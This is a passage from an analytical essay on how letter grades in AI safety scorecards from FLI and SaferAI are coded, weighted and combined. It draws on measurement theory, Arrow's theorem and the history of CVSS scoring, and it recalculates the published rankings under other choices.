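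One way to answer Michell is to pick an attribute that certainly is a quantity, such as the probability that a developer's models cause a catastrophe within a year. It has a true zero, and half of it is a meaningful amount. Someone then has to say what probability goes with each letter grade. Suppose, for illustration, that each step up the letter scale halves the risk in a domain and that the risks of different domains add up. If a C- leaves one unit of risk, an F leaves 16 and a B leaves a sixteenth. A developer with a B and an F carries about 16 units, and one with two grades of C- carries 2. The worst grade can account for almost all of the total, and the gap between F and D- is 2,048 times the gap between A and A+, instead of about twice as large. Nobody has evidence for this particular coding, but it shows that a justified coding would need to link the letters to a quantity.

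### From the grades to the developers

The argument continues. Uher (2021), in *Psychometrics is not measurement*, takes a position close to Michell's, describing psychometrics as the modelling of data. She also co-wrote the editorial of *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement* (2025), a collection of papers on these problems. By contrast, Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, separates Stevens's concerns from the assumptions of statistical methods, which rarely include scale type. He advises researchers to check those assumptions instead of following Stevens's list, but grants that scale type can affect whether they hold.

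The most useful recent contribution for scorecards is Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*. He calls the two camps libertarians and bureaucrats and thinks each is right about a different inference. In his example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The women's ratings average 2.1 and the men's 3.2, and the difference is statistically significant on a standard test. He thinks the libertarians are right that she may conclude that men and women answer differently, but the bureaucrats are right that she needs more than this result to conclude anything about how satisfied they are. Mayo-Wilson calls the first conclusion a statistical hypothesis, which is about numbers on a fixed scale, and the second a research hypothesis, which is about something beyond the survey.

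Geoffrey Loftus raised a relevant problem in memory research in 1978. In one illustration, one group's rate of correct recall drops by about 25 percentage points between two tests, and another group's drops by about 8. The second group may have lost more memory strength, even though the first seems to be forgetting faster. If recall depends on memory strength along a suitable curve, strength can fall by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.3 in the second. Claims that one developer improved more than another can be reversed in the same way.

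According to Mayo-Wilson, inferring a claim about an attribute from numbers is logically valid when two conditions hold. The claim must be meaningful, which means that it holds on all permissible scales or on none, and the numbers must form one of those scales. "Anthropic is safer than OpenAI" could meet the first condition. "Anthropic's safety score is 2.66" cannot be turned into a claim about safety without a unit, just as "Ada is three taller than Boris", his example, is nonsense without "inches".

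Mayo-Wilson also notes that ordinal evidence is sometimes enough for a conclusion about averages. If every runner on one cross-country team finishes ahead of every runner on another, the first team has the faster average time, even if nobody timed the race. When the teams are the same size, the dominance result requires only that the first team's fastest runner beat the other team's fastest, its second-fastest beat their second-fastest, and so on. The same reasoning applies to grades if safety comes in amounts, a given letter always stands for the same amount, and better letters stand for more. A developer whose grades dominate another's then has the higher average amount of safety, whatever the amounts are. If neither developer dominates, a conclusion about their averages requires evidence about how far apart the grades are. Mayo-Wilson's conditions concern strict proof, and he points out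 that many strong arguments fall short of that, so good evidence that the grades are roughly evenly spaced could still justify ranking the two.

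## Rules for combining grades from several domains

Even if all the experts agreed on the order of developers within every domain, combining the domains would be difficult, because a C in governance may not be worth the same as a C in existential safety. FLI ties its letters to standards of performance, but there is no obvious common measure for how a company oversees itself and how it plans to control superhuman AI, and different experts may apply the standards in each domain. Rules for combining grades make different assumptions about how grades compare across domains, and one rule can put a developer first while another puts the same developer last.

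### What the order within each domain settles

Here are invented grades for three developers in three domains:

| Developer | Testing | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | F |
| Y | C | C | C |
| Z | D | D | D |

Y ranks ahead of Z because its grade is at least as high as Z's in every domain and higher in at least one. This is called domain-by-domain dominance, and it doesn't require comparing grades across domains. The result holds for any positive weights and any numbers assigned to the grades in each domain, as long as higher grades get higher numbers.

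Dominance does not rank X against Y or Z, because X is better at testing and governance but worse on existential safety. This differs from a tie, in which raising Y's governance grade to a C+ would put Y ahead. After that change, X would still have the better grade in two domains and the worse grade in one, so dominance would still not rank X against Y.

Adding domains makes dominance rarer. If a coin toss decided which of two developers was better in each domain, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three domains, but only 1 time in 32 with six. Real domains are probably more closely related than that, since a company that takes one kind of safety seriously often takes the others seriously too. Still, dominance doesn't settle the choice between X and Y, so a customer has to make a further assumption to choose between them.

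### Six rules applied to the same grades

The results below come from six common rules. All six weight the three domains equally, and the two means use A = 4, B = 3, C = 2, D = 1 and F = 0. The geometric mean multiplies a developer's three values and takes the cube root. Pairwise majority compares developers two at a time and gives the higher rank to the one with the better grade in more domains. The Borda count gives two points for first place in a domain, one for second and none for last.

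| Rule | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | X, Y, Z |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Y, Z, X |
| Median | B | C | D | X, Y, Z |
| Lowest grade | F | C | D | Y, Z, X |
| Pairwise majority | beats Y and Z | beats Z | beats neither | X, Y, Z |
| Borda count | 4 | 4 | 1 | X and Y tied, then Z |

X comes first under three rules, last under two, and joint first under the Borda count. Each rule needs a different assumption.

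Averaging assumes that a one-letter step is worth the same in every domain, so that gaining a letter in testing makes up for losing one in existential safety. It doesn't assume that the same letter reflects the same standard in each domain. If a lenient panel raised everyone's existential safety grade by one letter, all three means would rise equally and the order would stay the same. Changing the weights can change the order, however. If existential safety counts for more than about 43% of the total and the other two domains split the rest evenly, Y leads. With the same even split, X is last if existential safety counts for more than about 71%.

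Using the median or the lowest grade requires a C to mean the same thing in every domain, but it doesn't require knowing the distances between letters. If the existential safety panel is so harsh that its F, D and C are equivalent to a C, B and A elsewhere, X's lowest grade becomes a C, and X ties with Y for first place instead of coming last.

The geometric mean needs a true zero in each domain. Adding the same number to every code never changes the order of the ordinary means, but it can change the order of the geometric means. If the codes run from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, the geometric means are 2.71 for X, 3.00 for Y and 2.00 for Z, so X moves up to second. If they run from 10 to 14, X leads with 12.21 against 12 for Y. An F means that a developer failed, not that it has zero safety, so the grades give no basis for choosing among these codings.

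Pairwise majority and the Borda count use only the order within each domain and a weight for each domain. The Borda count also treats each step in the order as worth the same, so a developer's points depend on which other developers are in the table. Without Z, X would beat Y by two points to one. Adding Z produces a tie, even though Z is worse than Y in every domain. Adding a few weak developers to a scorecard that used the Borda count could therefore change the order of its leaders.

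### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority has a different problem, because it does not always produce a ranking. Suppose we change one grade and give Z an A in governance instead of a D. X still beats Y in testing and governance, and Y still beats Z in testing and existential safety, but Z now beats X in governance and existential safety. Every developer loses to another by two domains to one, so no ranking is consistent with all three results. Under the Borda count, the developers tie with three points each.

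The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this trouble is not confined to majority voting. His theorem is about combining voters' rankings into one, but domains can take the place of voters. It then covers any rule that takes each domain's order of three or more developers and returns an overall order, possibly with ties. In its modern form, the theorem has four conditions:

- The rule returns a complete and consistent order for every possible combination of domain orders.
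- If every domain puts Y above Z, the overall order does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each domain orders those two, not on where Z stands.
- No single domain is a dictator, whose order of any two developers always prevails.

No rule meets all four.

A short proof covers rules that treat all domains alike and all developers alike. Under the third condition, such a rule can compare two developers only by counting the domains that favour each. In the altered table, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. The overall order is circular whether a two-to-one win puts the winner or the loser ahead, so the rule must treat two-to-one as a tie. In the original table, X beats both Y and Z by two to one. X therefore ties with both, so Y and Z must tie with each other. This violates the second condition, because Y is better than Z in every domain. Arrow's full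 proof shows that treating domains unequally doesn't help unless one domain always decides the order.

Scorecard publishers can give up or relax one of the conditions. Domain-by-domain dominance gives up only completeness. A common grading language, in which a C means the same in every domain, relaxes the third condition. Under Arrow's rules, the ranking of X and Y can depend only on their order in each domain. With a common language, it can also depend on their grades, but still not on Z's. The lowest-grade rule then meets all the other conditions. This works only if raters grade against fixed standards. If they lower everyone's grades when a strong newcomer arrives, the newcomer can again affect the order of the others.

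### Majority judgment

In 2007, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, a voting method that relies on a common grading language. Voters grade each candidate in words such as "good" or "acceptable", and the candidate's result is the median grade. If the number of voters is even, the result is the lower of the two middle grades, so that a majority always supports at least that grade. To break a tie, the method removes one copy of the median grade from each tied candidate and compares their new medians.

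To apply majority judgment to a scorecard, we treat each domain as a voter. Suppose a developer W has a B, a C and a D. W and Y both have a median of C, so we break the tie by removing one C from each. This leaves W with a B and a D, whose lower middle grade is D, and Y with two Cs, so Y ranks higher. In the altered table where pairwise majority failed, the medians are B for X, C for Y and D for Z, so majority judgment ranks them in that order without converting letters to numbers.

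X comes first in that order even though Z has better grades in two of the three domains, which illustrates an objection to the method. Balinski and Laraki accept such results because they consider the grades more informative than head-to-head wins.

Adding a domain to a scorecard can move a developer ahead of one that did better in that domain, which is harder to accept. Suppose the original table adds information security, where X gets a D and Y gets an F. X now has A, B, D and F, so its lower middle grade is a D. Y has three Cs and an F, so its lower middle grade is a C, and it overtakes X.

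The most serious objection to using the median for a safety rating is that it ignores extremes. X would have a median of B whether its existential safety grade was an F or a B. This is acceptable in an election to the extent that a majority of people has some claim to decide, but that reason doesn't apply when higher grades in testing and governance override an F in existential safety.

Majority judgment discourages strategic grading, but this advantage, one of its main ones, is largely lost when the grades come from domains instead of voters, because domain grades aren't votes cast to sway the result. A voter who thinks a candidate deserves a D, below a median of C, gains nothing by exaggerating to an F. The method is better suited to the earlier step of combining several experts' grades within a domain, where it would limit the influence of a single hostile or overgenerous expert.

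### Trade-offs and floors

The OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that weights in a compensatory rule such as the mean act as exchange rates, although people who design indices usually think of them as measures of importance. Suppose existential safety counts for half of a score, and testing and governance for a quarter each. The designer may only have meant that existential safety is twice as important as testing, but under these weights two extra letter grades in testing cancel the loss of one in existential safety.

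The choice of weights can change a ranking substantially. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on a technology index under five weighting methods. Finland comes first, or joint first, every time. Norway is fifth when each country gets the weights that favor it most, but 16th when the weights come from experts' judgments of which indicators matter more.

A geometric mean still allows compensation, but less of it at the bottom of the scale. If a developer has a B and a D, coded as 3 and 1, raising either grade by a letter has the same effect on the ordinary mean. But the product, whose square root is the geometric mean, rises from 3 to 6 if the D improves and only to 4 if the B improves. The OECD handbook notes that the geometric mean therefore gives countries more incentive to fix their weak points. It considers both means unsuitable when a gain in one area can't make up for a loss in another,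 for example if no economic gain can make up for damage to the environment.

For such cases the handbook suggests methods that look for a compromise between goals using only the order within each one. They can be slow with many countries because the number of possible rankings grows so fast, but nine developers have only 362,880 possible rankings, which a computer can check quickly. These methods prevent a huge lead in one domain from offsetting losses elsewhere, but they also hide how large a failure is. If we rank the developers in the original table by pairwise majority, which also uses only the order within each domain, X's F counts only as one last place, and X still wins.

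A safety rating may instead need a floor, a minimum grade that a developer must reach in a given domain regardless of its other grades. The argument for floors is that a single weakness can be enough to cause a catastrophe. A floor of D in every domain removes X from the invented table, and any of the six rules can then rank Y above Z.

A floor also requires fewer assumptions than the lowest-grade rule. That rule requires the publisher to decide whether a D in governance equals a D in existential safety. A floor avoids this because the publisher can define each minimum in the domain's own terms, such as a control plan that outside experts find credible. The lowest-grade rule also gives the same result to a developer with one F and a developer with all Fs, unless it then compares their second-lowest grades.

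Floors also have drawbacks. A small grading error near the minimum can move a developer from the top of the table to exclusion, and someone has to decide where to set the minimum. In FLI's July 2026 index, a floor of D- in existential safety would exclude six of the nine developers. Some safety measures can also replace each other. For example, SaferAI accepts rigorous external evaluation in place of internal evaluation, so a separate floor for each would penalise a developer for a reasonable choice. Separate floors make the most sense for domains that guard against different dangers.

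The AI Pluralism Index rates AI developers on how far the people affected by AI can influence it. It has four equally weighted parts: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Many of its items have three ordered levels, coded 0, 0.5 and 1. The overall score is an ordinary mean, so high scores on some parts can fully offset low scores on others. For procurement and safety-critical uses, however, Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, recommends separate minimums for the overall score, for each of the four parts, and for coverage, which is the share of items on which the index found evidence.

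The floors apply to a cautious version of the score that counts missing evidence as zero, which lowers scores considerably because coverage is low. OpenAI leads the pilot results with 0.32 out of 1, but that figure averages only the items with evidence, about 40% of the total. If coverage were the same in all four parts, OpenAI's cautious score would be about 0.13, and its score with full marks for every missing item would be about 0.73. Mushkani keeps the recommendation in the 2026 conference proceedings but does not specify how high the floors should be, so buyers would have to set them. Mushkani advises buyers to use the index more as a checklist than as a ranking.

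### How software security changed its scoring

A similar dispute arose over the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst describes a flaw by choosing among ordered categories that record, for example, whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet or needs to touch the device. Version 3 gave each category a number and combined the numbers in a complicated equation.

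In a December 2018 white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute objected that the CVSS equation does arithmetic on ordinal categories without justification. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* described CVSS as "taking complex qualitative data and then putting it on a number line". The researchers also argued, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, that too many organisations treated the basic severity score as a measure of their own risk. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2021), Spring, Householder and colleagues repeated the main objection, that the standard's maintainers had never justified the formula "either formally or empirically".

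A later empirical test, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), supported the formula. It used 66 combinations of categories that cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS compared the combinations by severity, and a voting procedure merged their judgments. The researchers then found the set of scores closest to the equation's that agreed with the merged judgments. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

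So arithmetic that looks unjustified can still reproduce expert opinion closely. The equation did so because its maintainers had built it to fit their own severity ratings of real flaws. No scorecard publisher described here has fitted its averages to experts' judgments of whole developers. The test also compared the equation with its maintainers' opinions, not with the damage that flaws cause.

Version 4.0 starts from such judgments. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the non-profit that owns the standard, explains the procedure:

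1. The maintainers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of categories into 270 sets of similar severity.
2. Experts compared representatives of the sets and said which was more severe.
3. The Elo algorithm, which rates chess players from the results of their games, turned these comparisons into an order.
4. Five of the more than 30 maintainers marked where they would divide the order into low, medium, high and critical, and the group averaged their choices.
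5. Within each of these four levels, a clustering method gave sets with similar Elo points the same score.

The experts judged whole combinations, so nobody had to decide in advance how to weigh ease of attack against the damage done. Each set's score comes from a lookup table.

Some of the old arithmetic remains, though. Averaging the five experts' dividing lines treats places in the order as evenly spaced. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification also adjusts scores within each set by counting how many category steps a flaw is below the most severe combination and averaging the resulting proportions. This treats the steps within each group of categories as equal. FIRST intends these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, which limits the harm if the steps are unequal. A large gap in Elo points between two sets means that experts would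 reliably call one more severe, not that it is much more severe.

Spring and colleagues proposed replacing the numbers with decision trees, in which each combination of answers leads to a recommended action, such as deferring a fix or making it ahead of the normal schedule. A full tree typically fits in a table of 30 to 100 rows, and anyone can dispute a single row. CERT/CC's current guidance, *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, gives the reason: "Decisions are not numbers." Spring and colleagues present their trees as hypotheses that still need testing.

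Safety scorecards could adopt either approach. A buyer could write down in advance which combinations of grades lead to a purchase, a request for more evidence or a rejection. A publisher that wants a ranking could ask experts to compare whole sets of grades with the developers' names removed. Nine developers make only 36 pairs, and adding invented sets of grades would show when the experts would accept a lower grade in one domain for a higher grade in another. The publisher would still have to combine the experts' rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again to that step, with the experts as voters.

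## Published scorecards recalculated under other choices

Changing the coding, the weights or the combining rule can reverse the order of hypothetical developers. FLI and SaferAI publish enough of their grades for us to recalculate their averages and see whether the same changes would reverse a real ranking. The grades and scores below are theirs. We did the recalculations, which use only simple arithmetic that readers can check.

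### The July 2026 letters under other codings

These are the domain letter grades in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July 2026 index. The "letter mean" is the average of a developer's six grades, converted to numbers using FLI's coding. For OpenAI, it is (2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 2.10.

| Developer | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Letter mean | Published score |
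|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
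| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

To see whether the coding matters, we sort each developer's letters from best to worst:

| Developer | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B | B- | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | C | C | C- | D |
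| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D | D- | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | C- | D | D- | F | F | F |
| xAI | D | D | D- | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | D- | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | D- | F | F | F | F | F |

The grades never rise from top to bottom in any column. Each developer therefore stochastically dominates every developer below it, which determines the order of all 36 pairs. As long as the domains have equal weights, the developers' average grades keep the same order under any numerical coding that preserves the order of the letters. For example, FLI could have made the step from F to D- ten times as large, or a tenth as large, without changing any developer's rank.

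FLI's method doesn't guarantee this, and I would not have predicted it. It happens because the developers with better grades in one domain mostly have better grades in the others too. It also means that ranking by the median or lowest grade can produce ties here but can't reverse the order of any pair. By lowest grade, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind follows with a D, and the other six have an F.

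The Future of Life Institute's web page uses a coarser coding that ignores pluses and minuses. Under that coding, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie at 2.0, but again no company overtakes another.

The sizes of the leads, however, depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. For example, Alibaba Cloud's lead over Z.ai consists of a single step from F to D-, and FLI chooses how large that step is.

### The weight of Current Harms

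Unequal weights can change the order of only five pairs of developers. In the other 31, one developer scores at least as high as the other in every domain and higher in at least one, so the order holds under any positive weights, even if each domain has its own coding. Those 31 include every pair with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Current Harms, which now has a weight of 16.7%, is involved in all five open pairs. The table shows the weight it would need for each pair to change places, if the other five domains share the remaining weight equally and FLI's coding stays the same.

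| Ahead now, by letters | Behind now | Weight of Current Harms that reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Alibaba Cloud | above 39% |
| Meta | Z.ai | above 44% |
| xAI | DeepSeek | above 36% |
| Z.ai | xAI | below 11% |
| Alibaba Cloud | xAI | below 3% |

Meta would lose fourth place only if Current Harms counted more than twice as much as it does now. xAI's seventh place depends on including that domain. Without it, xAI's five remaining grades average 0.54, against 0.48 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.34 for Z.ai, so xAI rises to fifth. DeepSeek and Mistral then have identical grades. Dropping any other domain doesn't reverse the order of any two developers, although Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai tie without Governance.

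xAI also does better under rules that use only the order within each domain. Under pairwise majority, it beats Z.ai by two domains to one and ties with Alibaba Cloud at two domains each. The Borda count, with half a point for each tie, gives Alibaba Cloud 18 points and Z.ai and xAI 15.5 each.

Whether xAI ranks fifth or seventh depends on what the ranking is for. The Current Harms domain covers results on safety benchmarks, protections such as watermarking, and the record of real incidents. xAI's F there follows reports that people used its Grok model to make sexualised images, including of minors. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school would very likely want to count that grade. A reader interested only in how developers prepare for catastrophic risks might well leave the domain out, and might also hesitate to give Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai credit for good benchmark results. FLI reports that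 one of its reviewers called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

### Scores behind the letters

Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in Governance, yet FLI ranks it one place lower, with an overall score of 0.87 against 0.88. No set of positive weights and no recoding of the published letters can produce that order. It must come from the unrounded domain scores, which FLI does not publish.

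The six unrounded domain scores must add up to six times the published total. For Z.ai that is 6 × 0.88 = 5.28, but its letter grades add up to only 3.4, so rounding removed about 1.9 points. Alibaba Cloud's scores add up to 5.22 and its letter grades to 4.1, so it lost about 1.1 points. If FLI rounds domain scores down, an F can stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's F and Alibaba Cloud's D- in Governance could therefore come from scores as close as 0.65 and 0.70.

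FLI seems to have rounded down. If it had rounded to the nearest letter, Z.ai's grades could total at most 4.9 points, for an average of 0.82, which is below its published score of 0.88. Meta's average could be at most 1.26, also below its published 1.32.

An F in the table doesn't mean that every expert gave an F. Z.ai's three passing letters can each understate the underlying score by at most 0.3 points, so the scores behind its three Fs must add up to roughly one point. At least one expert must therefore have given Z.ai a passing grade in a domain where the table shows an F. By the same calculation, the scores behind Mistral's five Fs also total about one point.

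This weakens the results above somewhat. The order of the letters holds under every recoding, but FLI's published ranking is based on finer numbers, which already give a different result from the letters for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. xAI's rise to fifth is uncertain for the same reason. Without Current Harms, xAI's unrounded average could be from about 0.63 to 0.79, Alibaba Cloud's from 0.64 to 0.71, and Z.ai's from 0.65 to 0.72. xAI is certain to pass both only if its unrounded score for Current Harms was below about 0.26, which would mean that nearly all the experts who graded it there gave it an F. FLI could settle the question by publishing 54 more numbers, none of which would reveal how any individual expert graded.

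### Grade boundaries and OpenAI's fall to a C

FLI also rounds down when it converts overall scores back into letters, which is why Anthropic's 2.66 is only a C+. All 30 overall letters in the four editions so far fit this rule. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise 15 of them.

The rule for converting scores to letter grades has the most influence on reported changes. In the July 2026 table, an arrow marks OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C. Its score had dropped by only 0.03 points, from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28, but this took it below the boundary at 2.3. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11, but neither has an arrow because neither crossed a boundary.

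If all seven experts had graded OpenAI in all six domains, lowering four of the 42 grades by one step, such as from a C+ to a C, would have lowered its score by about 0.03. FLI's experts did not all grade every domain, so it probably took fewer changes.

The small change in OpenAI's total also hides larger changes in individual grades. Its grades fell in Risk Assessment (from B to C+), Governance and Information Sharing, and rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety. These five grades show much more about what changed at OpenAI than the arrow does. They still need careful reading, though. FLI announces that OpenAI "now leads in Risk Assessment", which is true even though its grade there fell.

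Rounding to the nearest letter would explain why the running text still gives OpenAI a C+, but the same sentence also gives Anthropic a C+, which this rule would make a B-. Neither rule produces both C+ grades, so one of the two letters given for OpenAI is probably a mistake.

If scores were rounded to the nearest letter in both editions, two of the five arrows in the table, OpenAI's and Z.ai's, would disappear. Meta would still rise, and xAI and DeepSeek would still fall. FLI also concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem because one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, and Axios repeated this. Only Mistral would fail with rounding, so the three Fs are weak evidence for the conclusion, though it may still be sound.

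### Earlier editions

The July 2026 ranking holds up unusually well. The table below gives the results of the same two tests for the other editions whose domain letter grades are available. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first edition.

| Edition | Developers | Pairs | Same order under every recoding, with equal weights | Same order under all weights as well |
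|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 17 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 36 | 36 | 31 |

In December 2025, the seven pairs whose order depended on the coding were all among the lower five developers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) scored these five within 0.19 points of each other: xAI at 1.17, Z.ai at 1.12, Meta at 1.10, DeepSeek at 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.98. In every pair of these five, each developer outscored the other in at least one domain. The letter grades support FLI's description of the five as a "next tier" below the leading three far better than they support the order within that tier.

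xAI and Z.ai show how the coding can decide a place. Sorted from best to worst, xAI had C, D+, D, D, F and F, and Z.ai had C-, D+, D, D, D- and F. Most of these cancel out. What remains is a C and an F for xAI against a C- and a D- for Z.ai. xAI leads if the step from C- to C is larger than the step from F to D-, and Z.ai leads if it is smaller.

FLI's coding makes those steps 0.3 and 0.7, so Z.ai leads xAI on letter grades, 0.95 to 0.88. With evenly spaced grades the two would tie. FLI published the opposite order, with xAI fourth and Z.ai fifth, so the ranking must again have followed the unrounded scores rather than the letters. I doubt anyone on the panel had a view on whether the gap between an F and a D- is more than twice the gap between a C- and a C, but a place in the ranking appears to depend on it.

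Seven months later, one of FLI's key findings was that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The scores partly support this, since Meta gained 0.22 points and xAI lost 0.52, with lower letter grades in four domains. But Meta would have come fourth even without improving, as its old score of 1.10 is still well above the 0.88 that Z.ai received in July. Meta moved up two places because the developers around it lost points, so any fair report of its progress should use the 0.22-point gain rather than the change in rank.

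Both movements may also be partly due to whether each company returned FLI's survey. Meta did not return it for the December edition but did for July, and xAI did the reverse. Returning the survey counts toward the grade for Information Sharing, where Meta rose from a D- to a D+ and xAI fell from a C to a D. The answers also give the experts evidence they use in other domains, such as details about the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. The published grades don't show how much of the change came from the survey.

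DeepSeek's scores are even harder to read as a trend. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave it 0.37 in July 2025, 1.02 in December and 0.47 the following July. Its safety practices could in principle have improved sharply and then worsened within a year, but the panel and the number of items also changed. The summary of the July 2025 edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), lists six experts and 34 items. The December edition had eight experts and 35 items, and the latest has seven and 37. Only four experts served on all three panels. Comparing the scores of those four alone would help separate changes in DeepSeek from changes in the panel, but outsiders can't do this because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

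### Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings

Anthropic leads FLI's index under every recoding and all weights. Its lead in SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks is much more fragile. Stelling and colleagues scored the two leading frameworks as follows, and four common rules for combining the scores do not agree on which is better:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
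| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| Mean | 34.25% | 33.25% |
| Median | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Geometric mean | 32.4% | 33.0% |
| Lowest score | 21% | 28% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by a point on the mean, the rule SaferAI uses. The two tie on the median, and OpenAI leads on the other two rules because its scores are more even. Anthropic's lead on the mean comes from governance, where it is 14 points ahead.

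SaferAI gives each dimension a weight of 25%. Anthropic leads by 14 points on governance, while OpenAI leads by an average of (6 + 7 − 3)/3, or 3.3 points, on the other three dimensions. If governance had a weight of w and the other three split the rest equally, Anthropic's overall lead would be 14w − 3.3(1 − w), which reaches zero when w is about 19%. Governance is arguably the dimension that written policies describe best, but it is also arguably the one for which they are the weakest evidence. Someone who discounts governance scores for that reason could easily prefer a weight of 15%, which would put OpenAI first.

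The appendix to the same paper has slightly different figures. OpenAI scores 25% rather than 28% for analysis, and 39% rather than 35% for governance. With these scores, Anthropic still leads on the mean, but OpenAI now also leads on the median, by 35 to 33.5, and the critical weight for governance remains about 19%. The appendix also gives totals of 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta, instead of 34% and 21%. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gave the same totals as the appendix in July 2025, so the two tables may record different rounds of scoring. The one-point gap between first and second place is about as large as the difference between the two versions of the totals.

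G42, which came third with 24%, depends on governance even more. It would drop behind Meta if governance counted for less than about 14% of the total, and behind Google DeepMind at less than about 12%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so readers may want to look at the individual scores.

Of the 66 pairs among SaferAI's 12 developers, 33 keep the same order under all weights, compared with 31 of 36 in FLI's July index. Part of the difference must come from the choice of companies, since FLI included several with hardly any published safety work. But SaferAI's finer scores also produce fewer ties, and a tie in one domain can't reverse a lead in another. In FLI's index, the lower six companies all got an F in Existential Safety, so that domain can't affect their order, which makes the ranking look more robust.

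### Equal steps instead of SaferAI's seven values

SaferAI's weights matter for the order at the top. Its uneven scale could matter too. The appendix of Stelling and colleagues gives the score and weight of every criterion, so we can recode a whole dimension. These are the scores for risk identification:

| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the known risks | 20% | 50 | 75 |
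| Justifies the risks it leaves out | 20% | 25 | 50 |
| Searches for unknown risks (two criteria) | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes models of how each risk could unfold | 16% | 25 | 25 |
| Has a precise method for those models | 11.2% | 25 | 10 |
| Feeds the results of adversarial testing into them | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Puts severe and probable risks first | 2.4% | 25 | 10 |
| Has outsiders validate the models | 8% | 50 | 25 |
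| **SaferAI's coding** | | **26.4** | **32.4** |
| **Seven equal steps** | | **30.5** | **33.6** |

The last row replaces SaferAI's values of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 with equally spaced ones: 0, 16.7, 33.3, 50, 66.7, 83.3 and 100. OpenAI still leads, but by 3.1 points instead of 6.0. The lead shrinks because equal spacing widens the steps at the bottom of the scale, where part of Anthropic's advantage lies, and narrows those in the middle, where OpenAI's advantage lies.

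For Anthropic to lead, the step from "barely acknowledged" to "partially addressed" (10 to 25) would have to be about 2.4 times as large as each of the next two steps (25 to 50 and 50 to 75). OpenAI gains 0.20 times the step from 50 to 75 and a net 0.12 times the step from 25 to 50, while Anthropic gains 0.136 times the step from 10 to 25. If the two later steps are equal, the required ratio is 0.32 divided by 0.136, or 2.35. One could reasonably defend such a coding by arguing that a company's first concrete sentence about a risk is worth more than any later refinement. But this is close to the opposite of SaferAI's view, and I know of no argument for it in the papers on these ratings.

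In this dimension, the coding changes the size of the lead but not which developer leads. The overall ranking is closer to changing. If we recoded only risk identification, Anthropic's overall lead would grow from 1.0 to about 1.7 points. Recoding the other three dimensions as well would widen or narrow that lead, depending on where each developer's scores fall on the scale.

### Weighting by the number of questions

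Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index counts the yeses to 100 questions, so it has no letter grades to convert to numbers and no explicit weights. But the number of questions on each subject acts as a weight, and these implicit weights caused a dispute within days of the index's release.

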